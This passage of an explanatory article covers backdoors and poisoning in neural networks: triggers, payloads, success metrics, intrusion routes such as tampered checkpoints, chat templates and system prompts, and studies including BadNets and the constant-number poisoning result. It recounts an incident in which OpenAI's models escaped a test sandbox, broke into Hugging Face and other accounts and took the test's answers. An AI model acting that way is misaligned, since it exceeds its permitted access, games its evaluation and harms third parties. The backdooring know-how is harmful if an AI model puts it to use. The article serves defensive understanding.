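# Intrusion into AI systems and the planting of backdoors in their neurons

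## What is being altered when an AI system is altered?

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends less on instructions a programmer wrote than on a very large set of stored numbers. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers over many examples. Anyone who can change the numbers, or the data, software and machinery behind them, can change what the system does. One such change is a backdoor, which leaves the system working as before until a chosen input appears, then makes it give an output that the attacker picked in advance. The word comes from ordinary computer security, where it means a concealed way around a login or an encryption scheme.

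Backdoors in neural networks are more than ten years old. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, credits Geigel with the first, in 2013. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, write that Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors to image recognition in 2017, in work known as BadNets.

### The numbers in the file

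The stored numbers are the network's weights, and the unit that uses them is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products together with one further stored number, the bias (which people usually count among the weights). It then puts the sum through a simple rule, the activation function. What comes out is a single number, the neuron's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a neuron with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5:

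(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.5 = 0.87

Perhaps the most common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, this neuron passes on 0.87. (The textbook instead uses the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.70 here.) Changing only the bias, to −0.5, lowers the sum to −0.13. ReLU turns that into zero, so the neuron contributes nothing for this input.

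A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. The list of numbers that an inner layer produces for a given input is the network's latent representation of that input. Jurafsky and Martin also give a small example of this. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its inner layer has two ReLU neurons. Both add the two inputs, and the second also has a bias of −1. The output neuron takes the first activation and subtracts twice the second.

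| Input | Latent representation | Output | Output after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle inputs have the same latent representation, so the rest of the network processes them identically. The last column, which is not in the textbook's example, shows the outputs after somebody changes one weight, between the second inner neuron and the output, from −2 to −1. Three of the four outputs stay the same because the second neuron's activation is zero for those inputs, so the weight has no effect. Testing only those three inputs would not reveal the change.

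The tester can try all four possible inputs. But Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, has about 494 million weights, and its input can be any text.

A checkpoint is one or more saved files holding a model's weights. Developers publish checkpoints, download them and adapt them by fine-tuning, which means further training on data for a narrower task. Someone who suspects a checkpoint can subtract from it, weight by weight, a trusted copy of the original, called the reference model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) starts from this subtraction. In the miniature network, the result would be all zeros except for a single 1, which would expose the tampering. Differences between real checkpoints are much harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights on harmless news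 articles changed more than 99.99% of the weights. So a changed weight is not evidence of tampering, and the subtraction alone doesn't show what the change does.

### Fooling a model, stealing it, changing it

An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer without changing its weights. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with small alterations that push the model to a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed-limit signs. Prompt injection is a similar attack on language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Neither attack changes the stored model, so it still answers other people's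 ordinary questions as it did before.

Theft also leaves the model unchanged, so users get the same answers as before and notice nothing. A thief can copy the checkpoint, or can query the model many times and work out details of its weights or design from the replies. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method model extraction and class it as a breach of privacy. The owner loses a secret, and the thief may learn enough to mount better attacks later.

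Backdoors belong with the attacks that change the system. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks as poisoning and divide them by whether the attacker controls the training data or the model itself. They leave break-ins on the computers that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but an intruder may combine the two kinds of attack, for example by using a stolen password to reach the checkpoint.

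The line between fooling a model and changing it is not entirely clean, since a backdoor also needs something in the input to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. The maker of an adversarial example looks for a flaw that normal training left behind, whereas a backdoor is a flaw that somebody put there. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line, excluding from its survey any attack that works through prompts or retrieved text alone, without updating the weights.

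### Trigger, payload and write access

In Khilar's example of a backdoor, someone fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model should give the correct one regardless, so a user who asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito should still get Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito.

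The phrase is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the backdoor. Agreement with the user's mistake is the payload, the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The model's everyday answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

Li and colleagues list several forms of trigger in the literature besides phrases, including long text templates, topics and cues from another language, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. According to *You Are the Trigger*, it can be spread in pieces over a whole conversation. Even fine-tuning the model can be the trigger, in which case a customer who adapts the model for their own use activates the backdoor without the attacker's involvement at that stage.

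Khilar's attacker changes the weights indirectly, through training. An attacker with write access can change them directly, which is not possible with only permission to query the model or a read-only copy of its file. Wang and colleagues, who had language models edit the weights of other networks, assume an attacker who has write access before the model is released to users. They do not assume that anyone could gain it through a public query interface. When a developer publishes a checkpoint, anyone who downloads it has write access to their own copy, and the victims are people who later run an altered copy, believing it is sound.

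Some alterations are not backdoors. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which further training makes a model generally more likely to comply with harmful requests, or to refuse harmless ones, without any trigger. An owner can find drift by asking ordinary test questions, but the same questions may miss a backdoor completely because it depends on a trigger.

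### Three numbers for one backdoor

Suppose a company uses a network to sort customers' letters by department, and an attacker wants any letter containing a certain phrase (the trigger) to be sent to Refunds (the payload). An examiner who knows the phrase assembles 1,000 ordinary letters and 1,000 that contain it. None of the 2,000 belongs in Refunds, so every letter sent there is a mistake. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload. The figures below are invented.

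| Model | Payload on 1,000 triggered letters | Correct on 1,000 clean letters | Payload on 1,000 clean letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | 950 | 4 |
| Precise backdoor | 980 | 947 | 5 |
| Loose backdoor | 980 | 947 | 48 |
| Damaged model | 980 | 610 | 5 |
| Always "Refunds" | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The precise backdoor has an attack success rate of 98%, a clean accuracy of 94.7% and a leakage of 0.5%. The model that sends every letter to Refunds has the highest attack success in the table, but its owner would quickly switch it off. The damaged model would look acceptable on leakage alone because its many errors are scattered over the other departments. The precise and loose backdoors differ only in leakage. If 20,000 letters arrive each day, the loose one sends about 960 of them to Refunds by accident, and staff there will question it.

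Wang and colleagues consider the same three measures together for this reason, though they call leakage the target-class false positive rate. When they count successful attacks, they leave out any input whose true label is already the attacker's target, because a correct answer would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. The invented test excludes these inputs too, through its choice of letters.

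The top row of the table matters too. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks triggered by a writing style or a type of sentence structure, and concludes that the backdoor was not the main cause of their very high success rates. It proposes subtracting a clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. In the table, this lowers the attack's success rate by four letters in a thousand, but the reduction can be much larger when the trigger rewrites the whole sentence.

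Leakage is the least settled of the three, because it depends on which clean inputs the examiner tries. Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using as the trigger a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. Clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model, and attack success was 95.97%, both close to ideal. When they inserted only the opening words, "I have watched this movie with my friends", the payload still appeared 94.41% of the time. Another shortened version of the sentence scored 92.65%, and a third 39.59%. The clean model never went above 7% on any of them. People often write such things in film reviews, so ordinary users would soon have set off the backdoor by accident. A test set with few such sentences would have missed the problem, so Yang and colleagues insert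 fragments of the trigger on purpose and report the average as a false triggered rate.

Small samples also make small differences hard to interpret. On 1,000 letters, the unaltered model made 4 errors and the model with the precise backdoor made 5, a difference that could easily be chance. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones for each configuration. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration. One-word triggers went off by mistake on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general queries, depending on the model. Two-word triggers did so on 0.2% to 0.3%, or about 10 to 15 queries in 5,000.

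None of this measures how well a backdoor evades a deliberate search. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of image classifiers, finds that researchers define stealth inconsistently. An attack that is hard to detect in the images can be conspicuous in the latent representations or the weights, and few of the attacks in the study were inconspicuous in all three.

### Four places to make the change

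Someone who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor through the owner's own training run. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes this as the common route. Someone with write access can edit the weights in a checkpoint or replace the checkpoint entirely. The surrounding software prepares the input, runs the calculation and handles the output. Altered code, perhaps in one of the open-source libraries that Vassilev and colleagues point to, can therefore plant a backdoor during training or change the answers of a sound model afterwards. The hardware holds the weights in memory and does the arithmetic, so tampering with it can make the machine compute with numbers that differ from those in the file.

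Comparing a checkpoint with a reference model can reveal a change to the weights on disk, but it doesn't protect against altered software or hardware, because the file may still be identical to the original.

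## How do intruders reach a model, and what have they done there?

Many people and computers handle a model before its release. Engineers write the training code, machines in a data centre run it, a storage system keeps the checkpoints, and a release process copies one checkpoint to the servers that customers use. Each step needs a person or program with permission to make changes, and an intruder has to obtain that permission unless they already have it.

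### Insiders and stolen accounts

Depending on the job, an employee may be able to alter the training data, the training code, a saved checkpoint or the instructions that a finished product follows, all without breaking in. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sued a former intern, surnamed Tian, alleging that he tampered with code in an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance dismissed him that August and later asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

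Nearly all the detail comes from ByteDance. Tian did not immediately answer emailed messages, according to Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The court had accepted the case when Chen reported on it in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, but that does not establish that the allegations are true. In a statement to the BBC, which eWeek describes, ByteDance denied social media claims that the intern had tampered with thousands of graphics processors and done more than $10 million of damage. It also said he had worked in advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab. In the lawsuit, the company claims that he interfered with one research project and that its official projects were not affected.

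Code that interferes with a training run can change the resulting weights or stop the run from producing any. The complaint against Tian is about sabotage, not a backdoor. Marketing-Interactive reports that ByteDance told its staff he had attacked the team's training tasks by writing and modifying code, and that this had used up resources. Failed runs would be expected to waste computing. Somebody planting a backdoor wants the run to succeed, because the backdoor is useful only if people use the finished model. If the allegations are true, an intern had enough access to disrupt training, but it is unknown whether the same access would have let him plant something subtler.

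A stolen account gives the thief whatever permissions its owner had. Hugging Face runs a public website, or model hub, where developers publish and download checkpoints. Programs identify themselves to the site with tokens, which work like passwords. A thief with a token that allows reading can download a private checkpoint. If the token allows writing, the thief can also replace the checkpoint, and everyone who later downloads the model from its usual address gets the thief's version.

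Hugging Face has had trouble before with stolen secrets, the passwords or keys that an application needs to use other services. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier incident involving the secrets of Spaces, the small applications that users run on the site. Among its responses, the company planned to retire its older read and write tokens once newer, fine-grained tokens offered the same features. Fine-grained tokens can restrict their holder to particular models or actions, which limits what a thief can alter.

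### Build pipelines and weight stores

A build pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns code, data and settings into a finished product. An attacker who controls it can alter the training data, change the training code, or swap one checkpoint for another after testing and before release. An attacker who controls the weight store, the system that holds the checkpoints, can edit or replace them directly. In either case, the customer receives the altered model from the intended company through its proper channel.

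Microsoft's researchers have demonstrated Lazarus, a technique for planting a backdoor in a model by editing a few neurons. It requires write access, which an intruder could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft therefore considers the models that a company builds itself vulnerable, as well as those it downloads from strangers.

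On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes other people's models, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure that month. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that Hugging Face's own services use. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models went looking for the test's answers and took them from Hugging Face's production database.

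OpenAI found that its models had also used publicly exposed login details to break into four accounts on four other services. They only read the contents of two accounts, but used the third to relay traffic and the fourth to store data.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces on its site. It also checked its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) and reported that they were clean. A fuller account, which Schneier (2026) posted on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five customer datasets that the intruder accessed, all apparently connected with the test, and no other affected customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Nobody has reported that the intruder altered any weights.

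How reassuring that is depends on what the investigators could examine. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code and no database write from the machines it looked at, and that both findings have limits. No tampered package went out to users, but the intruders may still have been able to send one. Hugging Face has not said whether any of the credentials would have allowed changes to a published model. These intruders wanted the answers to a test and had no obvious reason to tamper with a model or package.

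### Uploads, model files and packages

On a public hub, an attacker can publish a tampered model without breaking into anything. The upload may contain altered weights, altered loading code, or both. It leaves the original model unchanged and affects only people who download the altered copy, so the attacker has to persuade them to choose it. Hive Security, a security blog, lists some ways to do this. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or two. In namespace hijacking, the attacker takes over a name that people already trust, for instance after its owner has given it up.

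The same blog describes a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face. The attacker copied the description of OpenAI's genuine privacy filter model word for word. Within 18 hours the fake topped the site's list of trending models, with more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. It came with a script that fetched commands from a remote server and installed an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other login details, on any Windows machine that ran it. The number of victims is unknown but probably well below the number of downloads, since only people who ran the script on Windows would have been harmed.

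This attack worked through the loading script and didn't depend on altered weights. But if a victim was a developer whose computer held a write token for a popular model, the thief could use the token to alter that model's weights at its real address.

Some model files can run code when a user opens them, even without a separate script. In principle, a checkpoint needs to contain only numbers and their labels. But a common way of saving objects in the programming language Python, called pickle, stores a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and those steps can include calls to other programs. When someone loads a hostile pickle file, their computer runs the attacker's instructions along with the legitimate ones, with whatever permissions that person has. The instructions might steal files, open a way in for later, or change the weights in memory after the file has loaded. File formats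 that can hold only numbers and labels avoid the problem.

In a post on detecting backdoored language models, Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a backdoor in the weights. The code is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. These scanners can't recognise altered weights, which are numbers that the computer multiplies and adds exactly as it would the originals. A file can therefore pass a malware scan and still hold a backdoored model. Reports of "malicious models" on public hubs often leave unclear which of the two was found, but the fake OpenAI release was a case of malware.

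Most AI software also depends on packages, pieces of code that other people maintain and that programs download automatically. A program may use a few packages directly, each of which uses several more. Someone who gets a malicious version of any one of them published can reach every computer that installs it. On a training machine, the malicious code could alter both the training and the saved checkpoints.

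On 31 March 2026 this happened to Axios, a package that helps JavaScript programs send requests over the web and has more than 70 million downloads a week. Microsoft (2026) reported that two new versions included an extra malicious package, which fetched further programs from the attackers' servers. The attack affected anyone who installed those versions, whether or not they had anything to do with AI. Microsoft described malware and did not mention changed weights. The risk for a company that makes models is that an engineer might install such a package on a computer that also holds the keys to the weight store.

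### Changing the instructions and leaving the weights alone

Companies that run chatbots usually give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation. Anyone who can edit these instructions can change the model's answers to every user at once. Editing them requires no knowledge of neural networks and doesn't change the weights.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated matters. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee made the change, though the company named no one and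 gave few technical details. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

A language model has no independent record of who edited its prompt, so Grok's reply to a user blaming a "rogue employee" isn't evidence that one was responsible. xAI reported a change to the prompt and mentioned none to the weights. The change wasn't a backdoor, because it had no particular trigger. Grok produced the material in answer to almost anything, so the public noticed at once. An instruction to produce it only when a user mentioned a certain company would have been much harder to spot.

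Models that people download have a similar weak point, the chat template. This is a small program, distributed with the model, that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the single text the model expects. It runs at every request, before the model processes anything. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that an attacker who distributes a model with an altered template can plant a backdoor without changing the weights, the training data or the computers that run the model.

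Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* examines templates in GGUF files, which bundle a model's weights with its template. In an invented example, the template tells the model to be a helpful assistant, but also to include a certain default password in the code whenever someone asks for login code. The request is the trigger and the password is the payload. Comparing the weights with a reference model would not reveal this backdoor, so anyone who checks a downloaded model has to check the template too. The template is readable text, so a person can look through it for odd instructions, which nobody can do with the weights.

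### Stealing weights and altering them

For several years, most public work on protecting weights was about theft. Later writers still use the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies. It covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and describes protecting a model's integrity as important but outside its scope.

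Theft and sabotage of a model can begin with the same kind of break-in. The RAND report lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the report, and the first two it lists are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Either could let an intruder read or rewrite the weights, depending on the permissions gained. After the break-in, theft and sabotage have less in common, and a defence against one may not protect against the other.

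Leading models take up terabytes of storage, and RAND researchers expect this to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, because a thief has to move so much data. Size gives no such protection against alteration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checkpoint takes up one terabyte and that an attacker wants to rewrite ten neurons, each with 10,000 weights of two bytes. The attacker has to change only 200,000 bytes, a five-millionth of what a thief would have to copy, and none of them has to leave the building. An alarm on outgoing traffic could catch the theft, but the alteration would not set it off.

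RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. This is true for keeping the model secret, but not for preventing tampering. People who run those copies still need them to match the developer's original, and a popular public model is an attractive target because so many people download it.

An owner who discovers an altered checkpoint can restore a trusted copy, if one exists, but nobody can retrieve a stolen checkpoint. RAND researchers knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

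Theft can also help an attacker alter a model. With a stolen copy, the attacker can develop and test an edit on their own computers, where the owner's security staff can't see. The edit doesn't affect the owner's customers until the attacker gets it into the model those customers use, which requires write access or a convincing upload under a false name.

### How well do laboratories guard their weights?

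*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by Irregular, a co-author's company, summarises the five security levels that RAND defined, from SL1 to SL5, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. Laboratories don't publish their own ratings. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker explains that an SL1 system can resist amateurs, an SL3 system can resist crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL5 system can resist a state that has made the laboratory a priority target. The speaker guesses that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The talk is undated, and the speaker stresses that no company has publicly confirmed any of this.

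A later RAND study on protecting the ideas and methods behind a model is no more definite. It judges that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". Work on the top level, SL5, is at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They describe SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. The standard sets out what a laboratory would need to do, but is not evidence that any laboratory does it.

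According to OpenAI's account of July 2026, its models were supposed to be working in an isolated test environment without direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to get out, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI doesn't mention any access to stored weights, which may well be better protected than a research environment. Afterwards the company tightened security on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it.

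Even a confirmed rating would only partly show how well a laboratory is protected against sabotage, because the RAND levels are about theft. Limiting how many people have access helps against both thieves and saboteurs, but limiting how fast data can leave a building helps only against thieves. A laboratory could therefore be strong on RAND's scale and still have a weakness in how it controls changes to its checkpoints.

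### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights of a model in use?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker's backdoor in the weights of a model in use. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique, according to Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, but this doesn't rule out backdoors planted by other means. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparing for such attacks, but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

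In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers uploaded an altered model to a public hub to show that it could be done. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT as its example when it claims that model backdoors have already appeared "in the wild". The demonstration is good evidence that such a model can get onto a hub, but no evidence that criminals or governments have uploaded one.

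How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real backdoor is to be discovered and reported. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that at least one widely used model contains a backdoor. If discovery and publication were 90% likely, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they were only 10% likely, it should fall only to about 18%. These percentages are invented, but the second case seems closer to the present situation. Ordinary use rarely exposes a backdoor, and customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights. A company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly, and a victim might take a triggered answer for an ordinary language model mistake.

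The known incidents came to light through signs that a good backdoor would not produce. Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about something else. ByteDance says it lost computing resources. The July intruder set off Hugging Face's monitoring and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The public record therefore consists mostly of conspicuous attacks, and it would probably look much the same whether or not stealthier ones were also happening.

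One reason to think weight backdoors really are rare for now is that attackers have had easier options. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI model could steal passwords with a short script, without understanding the model's neurons. Backdoors may become more common as companies let models run commands and read private files, because a hidden trigger in such a model is worth more to an attacker. The absence of reports would be stronger evidence that backdoors are rare if companies regularly compared the checkpoints they run with reference models and published how many they had checked.

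## How does poisoned training plant a backdoor?

During training, the network answers an example, a formula measures how far the answer is from the example's label, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure doesn't check whether the label is true. Data poisoning exploits this by using falsely labeled examples that pair a trigger with a chosen answer. These examples adjust the weights just as correctly labeled ones do.

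### A bright pixel and a yellow note

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained the network on the copies and originals together. That corner is always dark in ordinary images of this kind, so the trigger could not appear by accident. They repeated the attack for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. On images with the lit pixel, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time.

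The second target was a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of the sign.

| Trigger | Stop signs classified as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |

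In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average accuracy doesn't show. An owner who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

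### Why the model learns the link and keeps its accuracy

Suppose the company that sorts letters by department uses a sorter much simpler than a real network. It has one weight for each word or phrase, adds up the weights of those that appear in a letter, and converts the sum into a probability that the letter belongs in Refunds. The word "parcel" has a weight of −3, because letters about parcels belong in Deliveries. The attacker's phrase has a weight of 0, because no letter has ever contained it. An ordinary parcel letter therefore gets a 5% probability of Refunds.

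The attacker now adds some parcel letters that contain the phrase and carry the label "Refunds". The sorter gets the first one badly wrong, so training raises the weight of everything in the letter, including "parcel" and the phrase. But the company has plenty of ordinary parcel letters, all labelled "Deliveries", and training on these soon brings the weight of "parcel" back down to about −3. These letters don't contain the phrase, so they don't reverse any of the increase in its weight.

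In the invented figures below, each poisoned letter raises the phrase's weight by half the sorter's error on that letter.

| Poisoned letters so far | Weight of the phrase | Refunds probability, parcel letter with the phrase | Refunds probability, ordinary parcel letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 23% | 5% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 53% | 5% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 85% | 5% |

After training on eight poisoned letters, the sorter sends any letter containing the phrase to Refunds and sorts all others as before. The result is the same with 1,000 ordinary letters or 100,000, as long as there are enough to preserve what the sorter has learned about the word "parcel".

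A real network has no spare weight reserved for the trigger, so training has to build a detector from neurons that may also serve other purposes. This is one reason clean accuracy can drop a little. Gu and colleagues looked for such detectors. In the digit network, they found filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that scan the image for a pattern) that responded to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the trigger was in the picture, so tests on clean signs would miss them.

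### How much poison does it take?

Gu and colleagues ran the whole training process and could use as many altered images as they liked. Their digit attack still worked when these images made up 10% of the training set. Large language models are first trained on billions of words, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Nobody outside a laboratory could supply a tenth of that text. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. If an attack did require a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it.

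Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and make sense otherwise.

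To measure the attack's effect, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the resulting text. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic, the similarity between model sizes was especially clear with 500 documents.

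The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest model. If the attack had needed a constant 0.1% of the training text, the attacker would have had to write about 7,000 documents of that length for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the largest. If the number of documents needed stays constant, adding clean text doesn't protect the model's owner. It may even help the attacker, since a laboratory that collects more text takes in more pages that outsiders can edit.

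One likely reason the count matters more than the share is that, as with the letter sorter, examples without the trigger do little to weaken the link. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

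A single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a very simple model. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models, which resemble the letter sorter, and for two-layer ReLU networks. The proof doesn't extend to language models, where 100 poisoned documents were too few.

These results don't show that 250 web pages would put a dangerous backdoor in a leading chatbot. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and gibberish is an easy payload to teach. The researchers told Fortune (2025) that the gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. One of them, Vasilios Mavroudis, worries more about a model that drops its safety training when it detects a certain sequence of words. Souly and colleagues produced that behaviour only through fine-tuning.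 They don't know whether a more complicated payload would need more documents, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product.

The poisoned documents must also reach the training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. That is far more than 250 documents, but a laboratory that filters its data might still discard documents that end in gibberish.

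### Ten examples in an hour

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an employee of the security company Semgrep, planted malicious behaviour in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Digital Trends reports that she began with a harmless change, fine-tuning a model to alter its JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after training on ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

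Paxton-Fear's attack, which used ten examples, is not comparable to the one that used 250. She fine-tuned a finished model herself, so her examples weren't mixed in with billions of words of other text.

The published accounts also omit most of the details an examiner would want. Digital Trends doesn't report the attack success rate, clean accuracy or leakage. It also doesn't describe a trigger, which a flaw must have to be a backdoor. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, does describe hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions.

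AISLE, another security company, describes a similar experiment more clearly. Its researcher fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The models included the payload in every answer to such requests and behaved normally on every other task he tried. Because the trigger is a kind of work, a kernel developer would set it off without typing anything unusual.

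Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result. But when Li and colleagues ran a range of published attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One attack, in which poisoned examples in one language plant a backdoor that works in others, had reportedly succeeded almost every time on larger models. It failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

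### What safety training left in place

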